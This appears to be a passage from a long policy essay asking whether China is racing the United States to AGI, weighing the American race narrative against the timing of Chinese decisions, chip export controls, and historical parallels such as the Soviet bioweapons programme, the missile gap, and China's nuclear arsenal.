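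Qian's argument has limits. She asks whether China could overtake the United States at the frontier during an American slowdown, so an advantage in electricity or factories matters little to her. It would matter more to someone worried about a long competition or cheap military drones. Chinese plans also succeed fairly often. The core AI industry may have reached the 2017 plan's target size for 2030 four years early, and a reader who had dismissed the plan as propaganda would have misjudged the industry's growth.

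### What the texts can still prove

Official texts are most useful as evidence of what superiors ask of their subordinates. In Chongqing's five-year plan, 11 of the 13 indicators are "expected", meaning officials should aim for them. The two binding indicators require that illegal information make up no more than 5 per cent of training data and that at least 90 per cent of what models generate pass content checks. The city can miss its targets for computing power, companies and research platforms more easily than its targets for content. This is better evidence of priorities than speeches about the importance of security, although the two limits may also be binding because they are easy to meet.

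Comparing texts written for the same readers over time is safer than comparing a domestic plan with a speech to a foreign audience. Successive five-year plans mention AI increasingly often, which shows that the leadership wants officials to pay more attention to it. This increase cannot show whether the leaders want a lasting lead, because a government that wanted better hospitals and factories would also mention AI more often.

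Admissions of failure deserve more trust than boasts. Xi had little to gain from telling officials that they were all building the same industries, or from telling the Politburo that China was weak in basic theory. Both statements fit what outsiders can observe.

Research on AGI, in a fairly strong sense of the term, has become part of at least one province-level programme. Chongqing's plan calls for its research institute for *tongyong* AI to work on systems that generalise across fields, learn and evolve by themselves, and make decisions based on values. That is much closer to AGI than to an ordinary chatbot. The institute is also to build a "large social simulator", like the one Zhu Songchun's team made in Wuhan. But the city wants to apply this research to emergencies, medicine, education and transport, and none of the plan's 13 indicators sets a target for how capable a model should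 be.

If Beijing mobilised the whole country for a race to the frontier, documents like this one should contain targets for model capability, some of them binding, and city governments would have to give up chips or electricity to meet them. A smaller project, with a few companies and a secret budget, might never appear in a provincial plan.

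## Has the American account of a race changed Chinese policy?

Since 2017, American officials and executives have warned that China is racing the United States for control of AI. In the strongest version of this account, whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world permanently. Chinese leaders who hear it could conclude that the United States means to dominate them and start racing to prevent that, in which case the American warnings would have helped cause the race they described.

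If China were already racing unconditionally, it would race whatever Americans said. Clear signs that American talk of a race had changed Chinese policy would therefore suggest that China races conditionally.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made this argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper he posted online in May 2025. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

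His claim is narrower than his title suggests. He accepts that the two countries compete over AI, and wrote with Kristy Loke in The Wire China that some rivalry is inevitable for now. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he sets out the assumptions behind the technical scenario, including that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader could keep its lead indefinitely. He calls it plausible that AI will reach such a point, but considers it fiction that China is trying to get there first. He and Loke think the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of a Chinese AGI to justify their work.

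The American account of a race could make itself true in two ways. If Beijing decides that Washington will never hold back, it has less reason to hold back itself. And if Washington acts on the account by restricting chips, being in second place becomes worse for China. In the earlier worked example, either change could turn a cautious state into one that races. A Cambridge essay collection, described by the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), similarly finds that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews the academic and policy literature and finds many grounds for challenging the comparison with the Cold War.

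These writers explain how the American account of a race could change Chinese policy. To show that it has, one would have to find a Chinese decision that resulted from it.

### How Americans have used the story

In May 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh published a preprint on the story's American history with the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, who edits the publication Transformer. Liu presented much of the material in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Their method is historical. They trace how the technology industry invoked China in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and what it was asking for. Liu also quotes specialists on Chinese policy. Companies and investors have used the story for at least five purposes:

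- **Public money.** In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.
- **Military contracts.** Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have meant military or government spending, because American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. His company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.
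- **Lighter regulation.** In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI".
- **Chip controls.** Dario Amodei warned that China could surpass America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first.
- **Chip sales.** Nvidia argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

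The last two uses support opposite policies, so belief in a race does not by itself settle what Washington should do.

The same language appears in companies' official submissions. OpenAI's comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan invoke China in every proposal, and Liu counts more than 30 mentions in total. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes similar passages from Google and Anthropic. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win the race. The host of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) says the Trump administration often uses the race to explain both its drive for more energy and its limits on AI regulation.

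This history shows who told the story of a race and what they wanted, but it shows less clearly whether the story influenced policy. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not pass. California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill, but the reasons he gave were other than competition with China, such as the bill's focus on the largest models.

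### The best case for a real race

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up in 2018, gave the most detailed official version of the American case. According to Lis Siegel, an Oxford researcher interviewed on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt in effect suggested the commission and then chaired it. In its 2021 final report, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

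Much of the commission's argument holds even if China has no interest in superintelligence, because better drones and targeting software alone would make its army more dangerous to Taiwan. The commissioners believed in the competition but also supported limits on it. They wanted Washington to seek Chinese and Russian commitments that only people would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and China affirmed something close to this in 2024.

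In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its first recommendation that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. It offered little evidence that China had such a programme. Its strongest argument is that if the first country to reach AGI might gain a permanent advantage, and a rival could hide its project, waiting for proof could mean finding out too late.

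Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, replied a month later that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would decide who rules the world, a country about to lose the race would have a strong reason to go to war before it lost. They also argue that a race would make people more likely to lose control of the technology. This is a good argument against an American Manhattan Project, but it doesn't show that China has no such ambitions.

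Others accept that the rivalry is real but don't accept every part of the American account. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks Washington is right to worry about China's military and economic gains from AI. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, also calls the competition real, but questions a strategy of moving as fast as possible at home while denying Beijing as much technology as possible. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between the superpowers.

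### Who gains from each account

Nearly everyone in this argument has something to gain from it.

| Who | What they argue | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz | Heavy regulation helps China | Fewer rules and faster construction |
| Palantir and Scale AI | The Pentagon must adopt AI quickly | Military contracts |
| Anthropic | America should withhold advanced chips | Weaker Chinese competitors |
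| Nvidia and AMD | The world should run on American chips | Sales in China |
| Researchers who favour cooperation | China is not racing to AGI | Funding, influence and access to Chinese colleagues |
| The Chinese government | The race is a false narrative | Looser controls and perhaps a slower rival |

The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a "critical asset" for American AI companies, but the companies do not all want the same thing from it. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Amodei, whose company Anthropic does not sell chips, described selling them to China as "mortgaging our future as a country", while Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip company AMD, saw an opportunity to spread American technology.

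Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has funded both research behind the chip controls and criticism of the story that helped to justify them. It funded CSET and RAND, which Liu thinks helped to shape the Biden administration's approach to China. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also the main funder of Transformer and supports the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. She discloses both facts.

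A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. The financial interests are a reason to check the claims against what China has done, and one way to do that is to look at the dates of Chinese decisions.

### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that began in China. Professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times the following year that the match had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. The State Council released its national AI plan sixteen months after the match.

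Official interest in AI predated AlphaGo's match against Lee. In July 2015 the State Council listed AI among the eleven fields of its Internet Plus programme, which promoted the use of the internet across the economy. The 2016 Five-Year Plan also mentioned AI, and the National People's Congress approved it the day after the last game, too soon for the match to have influenced the drafters. AlphaGo may still help to explain why AI later received its own national plan, with goals for 2030.

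The White House published two reports on AI in October 2016 and a third in December. The Chinese plan said that the major developed countries had been issuing AI plans and policies to strengthen their competitiveness and security. Its drafters were evidently watching other governments, and the American reports were among the best known. But those reports were mainly about research funding, jobs and safety, and did not call for a race with China. The Chinese plan also has passages on law, ethics and safety, some of which may have been influenced by the American reports.

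Domestic conditions also contributed. China's growth was slowing, officials wanted new industries, and companies such as Baidu had been investing in AI for years. These conditions would probably have led to some kind of national plan without AlphaGo or the White House reports, though perhaps a later or less ambitious one.

The American race story cannot have caused the 2017 plan, because it came afterwards and the plan itself influenced it. Liu dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication. Siegel says that China saw itself as an underdog when it wrote the plan, but that Americans received it as a "Sputnik moment", like the Soviet satellite launch that shocked them in 1957. Schmidt began warning loudly about China later in 2017.

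### Did the chip controls raise spending on self-reliance?

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that America had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Few Chinese texts express a wish for lasting superiority as plainly as Sullivan did.

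The race to AGI was at most one reason for the controls. Liu finds that worries about AGI partly motivated them, and that some of the officials responsible came from organisations that study extreme risks from AI. But the government justified the controls mainly by citing the chips' military uses, and it introduced them a month before ChatGPT made AGI a common topic in Washington. It might well have imposed them even if nobody had predicted superintelligence.

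The state's main chip fund gives a rough measure of how Beijing responded.

| Round | Date | Size | Earlier American action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 139 billion yuan | No comparable chip controls |
| Second | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Sanctions on the Chinese telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei |
| Third | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | The controls of October 2022 and their tightening a year later |

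The second round was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the third was 69 per cent larger than the second. The increases fit the view that American pressure raised Chinese spending, but Beijing was already funding a domestic chip industry in the first round. The rounds came five years apart, so a third was due in 2024 regardless of what Washington did.

The size of Beijing's response may have had other causes too. ChatGPT had increased demand for AI chips everywhere, and China's property slump gave banks and local governments a reason to look for other industries to finance. The response was not automatic either. In January 2023 Bloomberg reported that officials were considering a pause in large chip subsidies, because the pandemic had strained the budget and earlier spending had led to disappointing results and corruption.

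The controls had a clearer effect on companies. Chinese purchases of chipmaking equipment rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to nearly $50 billion in 2024, partly because factories were stocking up before Washington closed more loopholes. AI companies that had preferred Nvidia's chips also had to consider Huawei's. This gave domestic chipmakers large customers with little choice, which subsidies alone had not done.

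By 2025 Beijing was itself turning away some American chips. An article from the Australian university UTS (2025) predicted that the dispute over Nvidia's H20 would bring a stronger push for self-sufficiency, from software to chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls and Chinese retaliation each lead to more of the other. It warns that a cornered China might look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps around Taiwan.

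The controls very likely sped up China's drive for self-reliance and made it harder to reverse. This is the best evidence that American policy has changed Chinese AI policy. But it does not show which kind of racer China is, because an unconditional racer would also have built chip factories after losing its supplier.

### "Winning the Race" and the complaint in Shanghai

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

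This is direct testimony that American language affected a Chinese debate, but it is weak evidence. It comes from one unnamed person, as reported by Sacks, who herself criticises the race story. A Chinese participant who only wanted Americans to tone down their language could have made the same complaint.

Chinese officials wrote more about safety in the year after the American plan appeared, which suggests that the plan did not badly weaken the advocates of safety. Days after its release, Premier Li Qiang told the same conference that China wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. The cyberspace regulator's principle of preventing loss of control and its draft rules on AI companions followed before the end of the year.

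A year later, an Irish Times headline, *China makes its latest play to become dominant player in AI* (2026), presented even the new World AI Cooperation Organization as a bid for dominance. This suggests that foreign readers can easily interpret almost any Chinese initiative as part of a race.

The participant may still have been right about arguments made in private. Official warnings are easier to issue than binding limits on companies, and the advocates might have won more of those limits without the American plan. The most obvious such limit would be a general AI law, which the State Council had been working on since mid-2023. But the State Council left the law out of its 2025 legislative plan, published in May, two months before Washington's plan, so something else had already slowed it.

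Earlier American decisions may have done the advocates more harm than one sentence in a policy document. Washington and its partners left Chinese institutions out of their international network of AI safety institutes. The United States also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted talks between Chinese and Western scientists on AI risks, on a trade blacklist. Washington's message was inconsistent, however. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the administration annoyed Washington's national security experts by deciding to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, even as it promised in its AI plan to win the race.

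Abiri argues that competition was weakening Chinese regulation before 2025. He thinks a security race helped persuade the cyberspace regulator to relax its draft rules on generative AI in July 2023, when it also dropped a broad licensing requirement. The changes came nine months after the chip controls, which fits his account. But Chinese companies disliked the draft, the economy was weak, and some of the draft's demands were unworkable, so officials had reasons to relax it even without a foreign rival. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts.

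Judging by its reactions to AlphaGo, ChatGPT and Mythos, Beijing has responded more visibly to American achievements than to American talk about a race. Either kind of racer would watch its rival's progress like this. The talk may still matter indirectly if it helps American companies get the money, electricity and light regulation they need to build the systems that alarm Beijing.

### The 863 Program and Made in China 2025

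China wanted to catch up in advanced technology long before Americans began describing an AI race. In March 1986 four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping proposing that China keep up with foreign advances in strategic technologies. Deng approved the proposal within days, and the programme became known as 863, after the year and month of the letter. It covered fields such as space, biotechnology, automation and information technology, and funded research on intelligent computers.

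This is strong evidence against the idea that Americans persuaded China to want advanced AI. But the scientists wrote their letter partly in response to Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1983 plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, and Eureka, a European research programme. They proposed to "track" foreign technology, which sounds closer to seeking parity than dominance. Because the ambition was partly a response to rivals, its age does not show that China would have held it regardless of what they did.

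Made in China 2025, the industrial programme the State Council launched in May 2015, is harder to explain as a reaction to Washington. Its planners borrowed from Germany's programme for automated factories. They wanted Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and key materials by 2025, and their priorities included chips and robots. They set these goals seven years before the American export controls, so the controls can explain the urgency of China's chip programme better than its existence.

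Neither programme directly contradicts Ó hÉigeartaigh. He claimed that Americans invented a Chinese race to superintelligence, not China's wish for better technology, and a government can spend decades trying to make its own chips without joining such a race. But the two programmes limit how much of China's present effort anyone can attribute to American talk of a race.

In 2018, during the first trade war, American officials attacked Made in China 2025 as a plan to dominate the industries of the future. Chinese leaders largely stopped using the name in public but kept funding the same industries.

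## What do the Soviet record and China's own weapons programmes show?

No agreement to limit AI exists, so nobody knows how China would behave under one. Many analysts therefore look to the Soviet Union, another one-party state that competed with America over technology. They use its history to argue that Beijing would cheat, that Americans exaggerate their rivals, or that centralised states are bad at using what they invent. China's nuclear forces offer more direct evidence, because they show how the same Party behaved during decades when it was far behind.

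### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. Britain proposed a treaty banning such weapons everywhere, and Moscow dropped its opposition in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed.

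The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 research and production facilities, many of them belonging to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. At least seven plants were ready to make biological agents if war with America seemed likely, and together could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. In October 1989, the director of one of the main institutes defected to Britain and described the work.

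American and British officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev knew it existed but denied it, and his own officers habitually lied to him. Boris Yeltsin promised in 1992 to abolish the programme, but he left the officers who ran it in their posts, and the work continued for at least some months. A leader of a centralised state may therefore be unable to keep a promise even if he means it.

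*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the decision largely to ambitious scientists. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons. American technology executives have cited China in much the same way when asking for public money.

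Soviet leaders may not have believed that the United States had stopped, so the Soviet Union may not have been the unconditional racer it appears to be. The FBI and the US Army were feeding false information to Soviet intelligence, and after November 1969 they sent messages through a double agent claiming that a secret American programme continued. Zilinskas thinks the general who led the Soviet programme probably told his colleagues that the United States had moved its work to companies and universities. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the American deception did not affect the Soviet decision. Soviet documents from the time are still classified, so neither view can be confirmed.

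Opponents of an AI agreement often cite this case. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States talk to China but sign nothing that would limit American companies. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stating that Beijing "intends to cheat". Their evidence is mainly China's record on trade agreements. That record suggests that Beijing will exploit weak enforcement, but it does not show what Beijing intends to do about AI.

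The comparison is weakest on verification. The British draft of the convention included on-site inspections, but the Americans and Soviets removed them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) attributes the failure to detect Soviet cheating to the lack of robust verification and the reliance on countries' own reports. The Soviet case is therefore strong evidence against an AI treaty that relies on trust, but much weaker evidence against one with inspections.

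Dodge and Hochberg reply that AI cannot be inspected, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. A footnote discloses that an AI model largely wrote this part of their article. They are right about how people use a finished model, but training the largest models is harder to hide, because it takes tens of thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. Limits on computing power would be fairly close to the tonnage limits in naval treaties, though R Street says that AI has no equivalent.

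*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that verification and enforcement should make a prohibited training run take over 100 times as long, so that a three-month run would take at least 25 years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have each side promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and other remote monitoring, as American and Soviet missile treaties did. It also cites past American laws that admitted defectors and Soviet weapons scientists, which is sensible because defectors told the West about the Soviet biological weapons programme. These measures would not be foolproof, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and Washington would find it harder to count Huawei's chips than Nvidia's.

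The temptation to cheat might also be greater with AI, because a hidden frontier model could be useful at once, for hacking or for building a better model. The Soviet biological stockpile still consisted of ordinary, unmodified strains by 1990. *Governing dual-use technologies* says that the Soviets prepared some agents for intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead, and the delivery systems he describes could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska. Two decades of deception therefore gave Moscow little it could have used against American cities.

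### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that Moscow would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960.

| When | Source of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|---|
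| Late 1957 | CIA | 100 by 1960 |
| Late 1957 | US Air Force | 500 by 1960 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | 36 by the end of 1960 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10 to 25 at that time |
| September 1961 | Air Force dissent | About 50 in mid-1961 |
| Known later | Historical research | Two at the end of 1960 |

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives the early estimates and the true figure. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, a declassified document published by the US State Department, contains the joint estimate of September 1961. An earlier joint forecast, in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, was 140 to 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961. America was never behind. The Soviets had found their first ICBM too cumbersome and put it on only four launchers.

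The error arose partly because analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, and politicians repeated the figures as forecasts of what they would build. The Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger threat, consistently gave the highest numbers. Nikita Khrushchev added to the error by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

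The boast probably backfired. The Kennedy administration deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although it knew by then that the missile gap did not exist, and the Soviet Union spent years catching up. A state that exaggerates its strength to deter a rival can give the rival a reason to speed up.

In their review of the "AI cold war" comparison, He and Heeks cite the missile gap and quote the view that Americans have a history of overestimating their competitors' technology. Claims in Washington that China has a secret AGI project deserve the same suspicion, because they also treat something China could do as something it is doing.

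China's AI, however, is much easier to observe than Soviet missiles were. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them, and the American government has done so. Chinese leaders also boast less than Khrushchev did, and both Xi Jinping and DeepSeek's founder have spoken of China's weaknesses. A mistake like the missile gap would be most likely in areas outsiders cannot see, such as unreleased models, military systems and the number of chips the state controls.

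Governments can also underestimate a rival. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that Washington underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would deploy for much longer than it had overestimated them, and he called the belief in constant exaggeration a "myth" (Wohlstetter 1974). A declassified estimate from the Office of the Historian shows how quickly the real force grew, with 205 to 235 launchers expected by mid-1964. People who had learned only to distrust alarming forecasts could have missed this increase. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised many Americans who had assumed that export controls would keep China further behind.

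### The Soviet computer network

Soviet planners tried for years to build a national computer network and failed. The standard accounts are Slava Gerovitch's article "InterNyet" (2008) and Benjamin Peters's book *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016).

In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a military computing specialist, proposed to Khrushchev that the armed forces' computers also help manage the civilian economy. The army did not want to share them, and Kitov lost his job and Party membership. Viktor Glushkov took up the idea in 1962. He directed an institute in Kyiv for cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. His proposed network would have linked a centre in Moscow to about 200 centres in large cities and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices, so that planners could see what the whole economy was producing and adjust their orders.

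Ministries disliked Glushkov's plan because whoever ran the network would know their business. Factory managers had reason to dislike it too, since many understated what they could produce in order to get easier targets. The statistical office and the finance ministry fought over who should control the network. In October 1970 the finance minister opposed the plan before the Politburo, which approved a reduced version. Each ministry then built its own system, and many of these could not exchange data.

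Americans had meanwhile taken the plan seriously. In 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that an all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give Moscow a tremendous advantage. He thought self-teaching computers might be running whole Soviet industries by 1970. He mistook the plan for a working system, as some readers of Chinese plans do today.

The case is a reason not to assume that Beijing can turn thousands of companies, ministries and provinces into a single AI project. But the two systems tend to fail differently. Soviet ministries prevented a network from being built, whereas Chinese provinces have built more data centres than the central government wanted. Chinese companies also compete for customers, so they can go ahead without waiting for the ministries to agree.

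Glushkov's failure does not show that a centralised state could not build a frontier model. His network needed thousands of organisations to share information they preferred to hide. The Soviet military built computer networks for air defence at the same time, but those had one customer and a clear purpose. Training a frontier model is more like the air defence project, because a single laboratory with enough chips, engineers and electricity can do it. Using that model throughout the government would be more like Glushkov's project, because many organisations would have to share information.

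### Ding's theory of diffusion

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and trained huge numbers of engineers, but it was much worse at spreading new technology through its economy. Soviet engineers helped pioneer continuous casting, a cheaper way of turning molten steel into slabs. By the late 1980s, Japan made over 90% of its steel this way and the Soviet Union less than 20%. Soviet managers had little reason to change. Stopping production to install new equipment could make a factory miss its target, and if the equipment worked, planners would raise the next target.

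In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses this weakness in a wider theory about technology and power. He argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it uses general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, machine tools and computers, than on dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits, as many scholars believe. General-purpose technologies take decades to raise productivity because companies must reorganise their work around them, so the country that benefits most need not be the one that invented them.

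Ding's main cases are three industrial revolutions. Britain did well in the first because it spread machinery through many trades. German and British scientists made many of the great discoveries of the second, but the United States overtook Britain because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and standardised its machines. During the third, in the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. Ding thinks the United States stayed ahead largely because its companies adopted computers more widely.

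In an earlier article, Ding measured what he calls China's "diffusion deficit". He separated the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, an annual comparison of countries, that reflect the creation of new technology from those that reflect its spread. China's average rank was about 14th for innovation and about 47th for diffusion. Ding concluded that people who judge China by its patents, top scientists and leading companies overestimate its power, as an earlier generation overestimated the Soviet Union's.

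The measure is rather crude. An average of rankings weights every indicator equally, and many of the indicators are adjusted for population, which counts against a country with hundreds of millions of poor rural residents. The data also predate ChatGPT. China has since adopted some technologies very fast, notably electric cars, and it installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Chinese managers, unlike Soviet ones, can lose customers if they fall behind. Still, a country that is good at installing robots can struggle to get ordinary offices to use business software, which is closer to what AI requires.

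Ding's theory also complicates one of the main arguments that China is not racing. If he is right that adoption is how a country overtakes its rivals, a government that wanted to surpass America could sensibly choose Beijing's AI+ programme, which is mostly about adoption, over a crash programme to build AGI. Many analysts take AI+ as a sign of modest aims. It does show that Beijing is not concentrating everything on the frontier, but Beijing may still want to overtake America.

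The theory would be a poor guide if AI began to improve itself quickly. Ding's cases took decades, which gave slower countries time to learn. If the first laboratory to automate AI research could increase its lead within months, invention would matter much more than it did in his cases.

### China's nuclear forces

China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. It then built surprisingly few of them. In the mid-1980s China had a little over 200 warheads, while the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 between them. As late as the 1990s, only about 20 of China's missiles could reach the continental United States.

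The political scientists Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros explained this restraint in a 2010 article, "China's Search for Assured Retaliation". Assured retaliation means having enough weapons for some to survive an attack and be fired back. Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping thought that nuclear weapons were useful for deterring attack and resisting threats but not for fighting wars, so they saw no need to match the superpowers. Political turmoil and the armed forces' limited role in nuclear strategy also slowed the development of a larger or safer force.

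Then the arsenal grew quickly. The table shows the Pentagon's estimates.

| Date | Estimated Chinese warheads |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s |
| 2021 | Over 400 |
| May 2023 | Over 500 |
| Mid-2024 | Over 600 |
| End of 2024 | Low 600s |
| 2030 (forecast) | Over 1,000 |

The last two figures come from the Department of War's December 2025 report, which also noted that production had slowed. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos across three large fields. China still has far fewer warheads than the United States, which keeps about 3,700 in its military stockpile, or Russia, which has over 4,000.

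American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, several times what it actually had. In 2020 the Pentagon expected the stockpile to at least double over the next decade, but by its own later estimates the doubling took only a year or two.

Poverty explains part of the early restraint. China was very poor in 1964 and could not have matched the superpowers even if it had tried. But by 2010 it was the world's second-largest economy and still had fewer than 300 warheads. For much of the period, then, its leaders could have afforded a larger arsenal and chose not to build one.

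Changing threats explain part of the growth. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and developed better missile defences, better surveillance and more accurate conventional weapons. A Chinese force just large enough to survive a first strike in 1995 might now be too small. On this view, China needed more weapons to achieve the same goal.

The timing doesn't fit perfectly, since the rapid growth came almost two decades after America left the treaty. Xi may want the arsenal of a great power, or a force large enough to discourage America from defending Taiwan. These motives can coexist, and a larger arsenal would serve all of them.

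Beijing stayed far behind the two superpowers in nuclear weapons for about half a century, although it considered the technology vital. It was not racing unconditionally for superiority, or even for parity. But nuclear weapons are unusual in that extra ones add little once a country can certainly destroy several of its enemy's cities. Nobody has identified a similar point in AI, so China's leaders might be much less willing to stay behind in it.

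Beijing refused to join American and Russian nuclear arms control talks, arguing that their arsenals were much larger and they should cut them first. In July 2024 it suspended its own nuclear talks with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan. A treaty that froze existing numbers would have left China permanently behind. From Beijing's point of view, the terms that Anthropic's chief executive proposed for AI in September 2026 had the same flaw.

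The Soviet Union's experience seems to have made Beijing more cautious too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* links Chinese scepticism about arms control partly to a belief that negotiations weakened the Soviet Union, and predicts that Beijing would see limits on its AI the same way. This is hard to reconcile with Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China strongly prefers AI arms control. The Council adds that China never had a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within a year of that crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests, after years of talks had produced nothing.

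### The "AI cold war"

Each of these comparisons is persuasive partly because of the wider idea that America and China are in a new cold war. He and Heeks examined 62 academic publications on the "AI cold war", along with government and think-tank documents. They trace the phrase to a Wired article of October 2018. In their view, people who speak of an AI arms race or cold war, rather than just competition, present the other country as a security threat. The term "cold war" also adds military connotations and leads people to look for Soviet parallels.

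Supporters of the comparison point out that most AI has military uses, that both armed forces are investing in it, and that some of the unknowns are worrying. He and Heeks accept that the rivalry has structural causes. They find three main objections to the label: it exaggerates Chinese strength, it serves American technology and defence companies, and it does harm, for example by driving away researchers of Chinese origin, making safety agreements harder and pressing other countries to choose a side.

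The objection about Chinese strength has held up worst. The academic publications all appeared by 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, and some of the evidence was doubtful even then. One index that He and Heeks cite ranked China 23rd for government readiness to use AI. That ranking was a poor guide to the AI strength of a country whose best models now trail America's by months.

Their point about other countries is stronger, because AI development involves more than the two sides of a cold war. By one count, the European Union held about as many AI-related company patents as China. South Korea wants its own AI industry, from chips to models, and hopes to sell its approach to governments that don't want to depend on the United States or China. The two rivals have also cooperated at times. In 2024, each supported a United Nations resolution on AI that the other had sponsored.

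He and Heeks say little about trade, although it is one of the largest differences from the Cold War. American trade with the Soviet Union never exceeded a few billion dollars a year, while America and China traded about $580 billion in goods in 2024. Trade on this scale gives both sides more to lose from a complete break, but it does not guarantee restraint, because it also gives them more ways to hurt each other, as the disputes over chips have shown.

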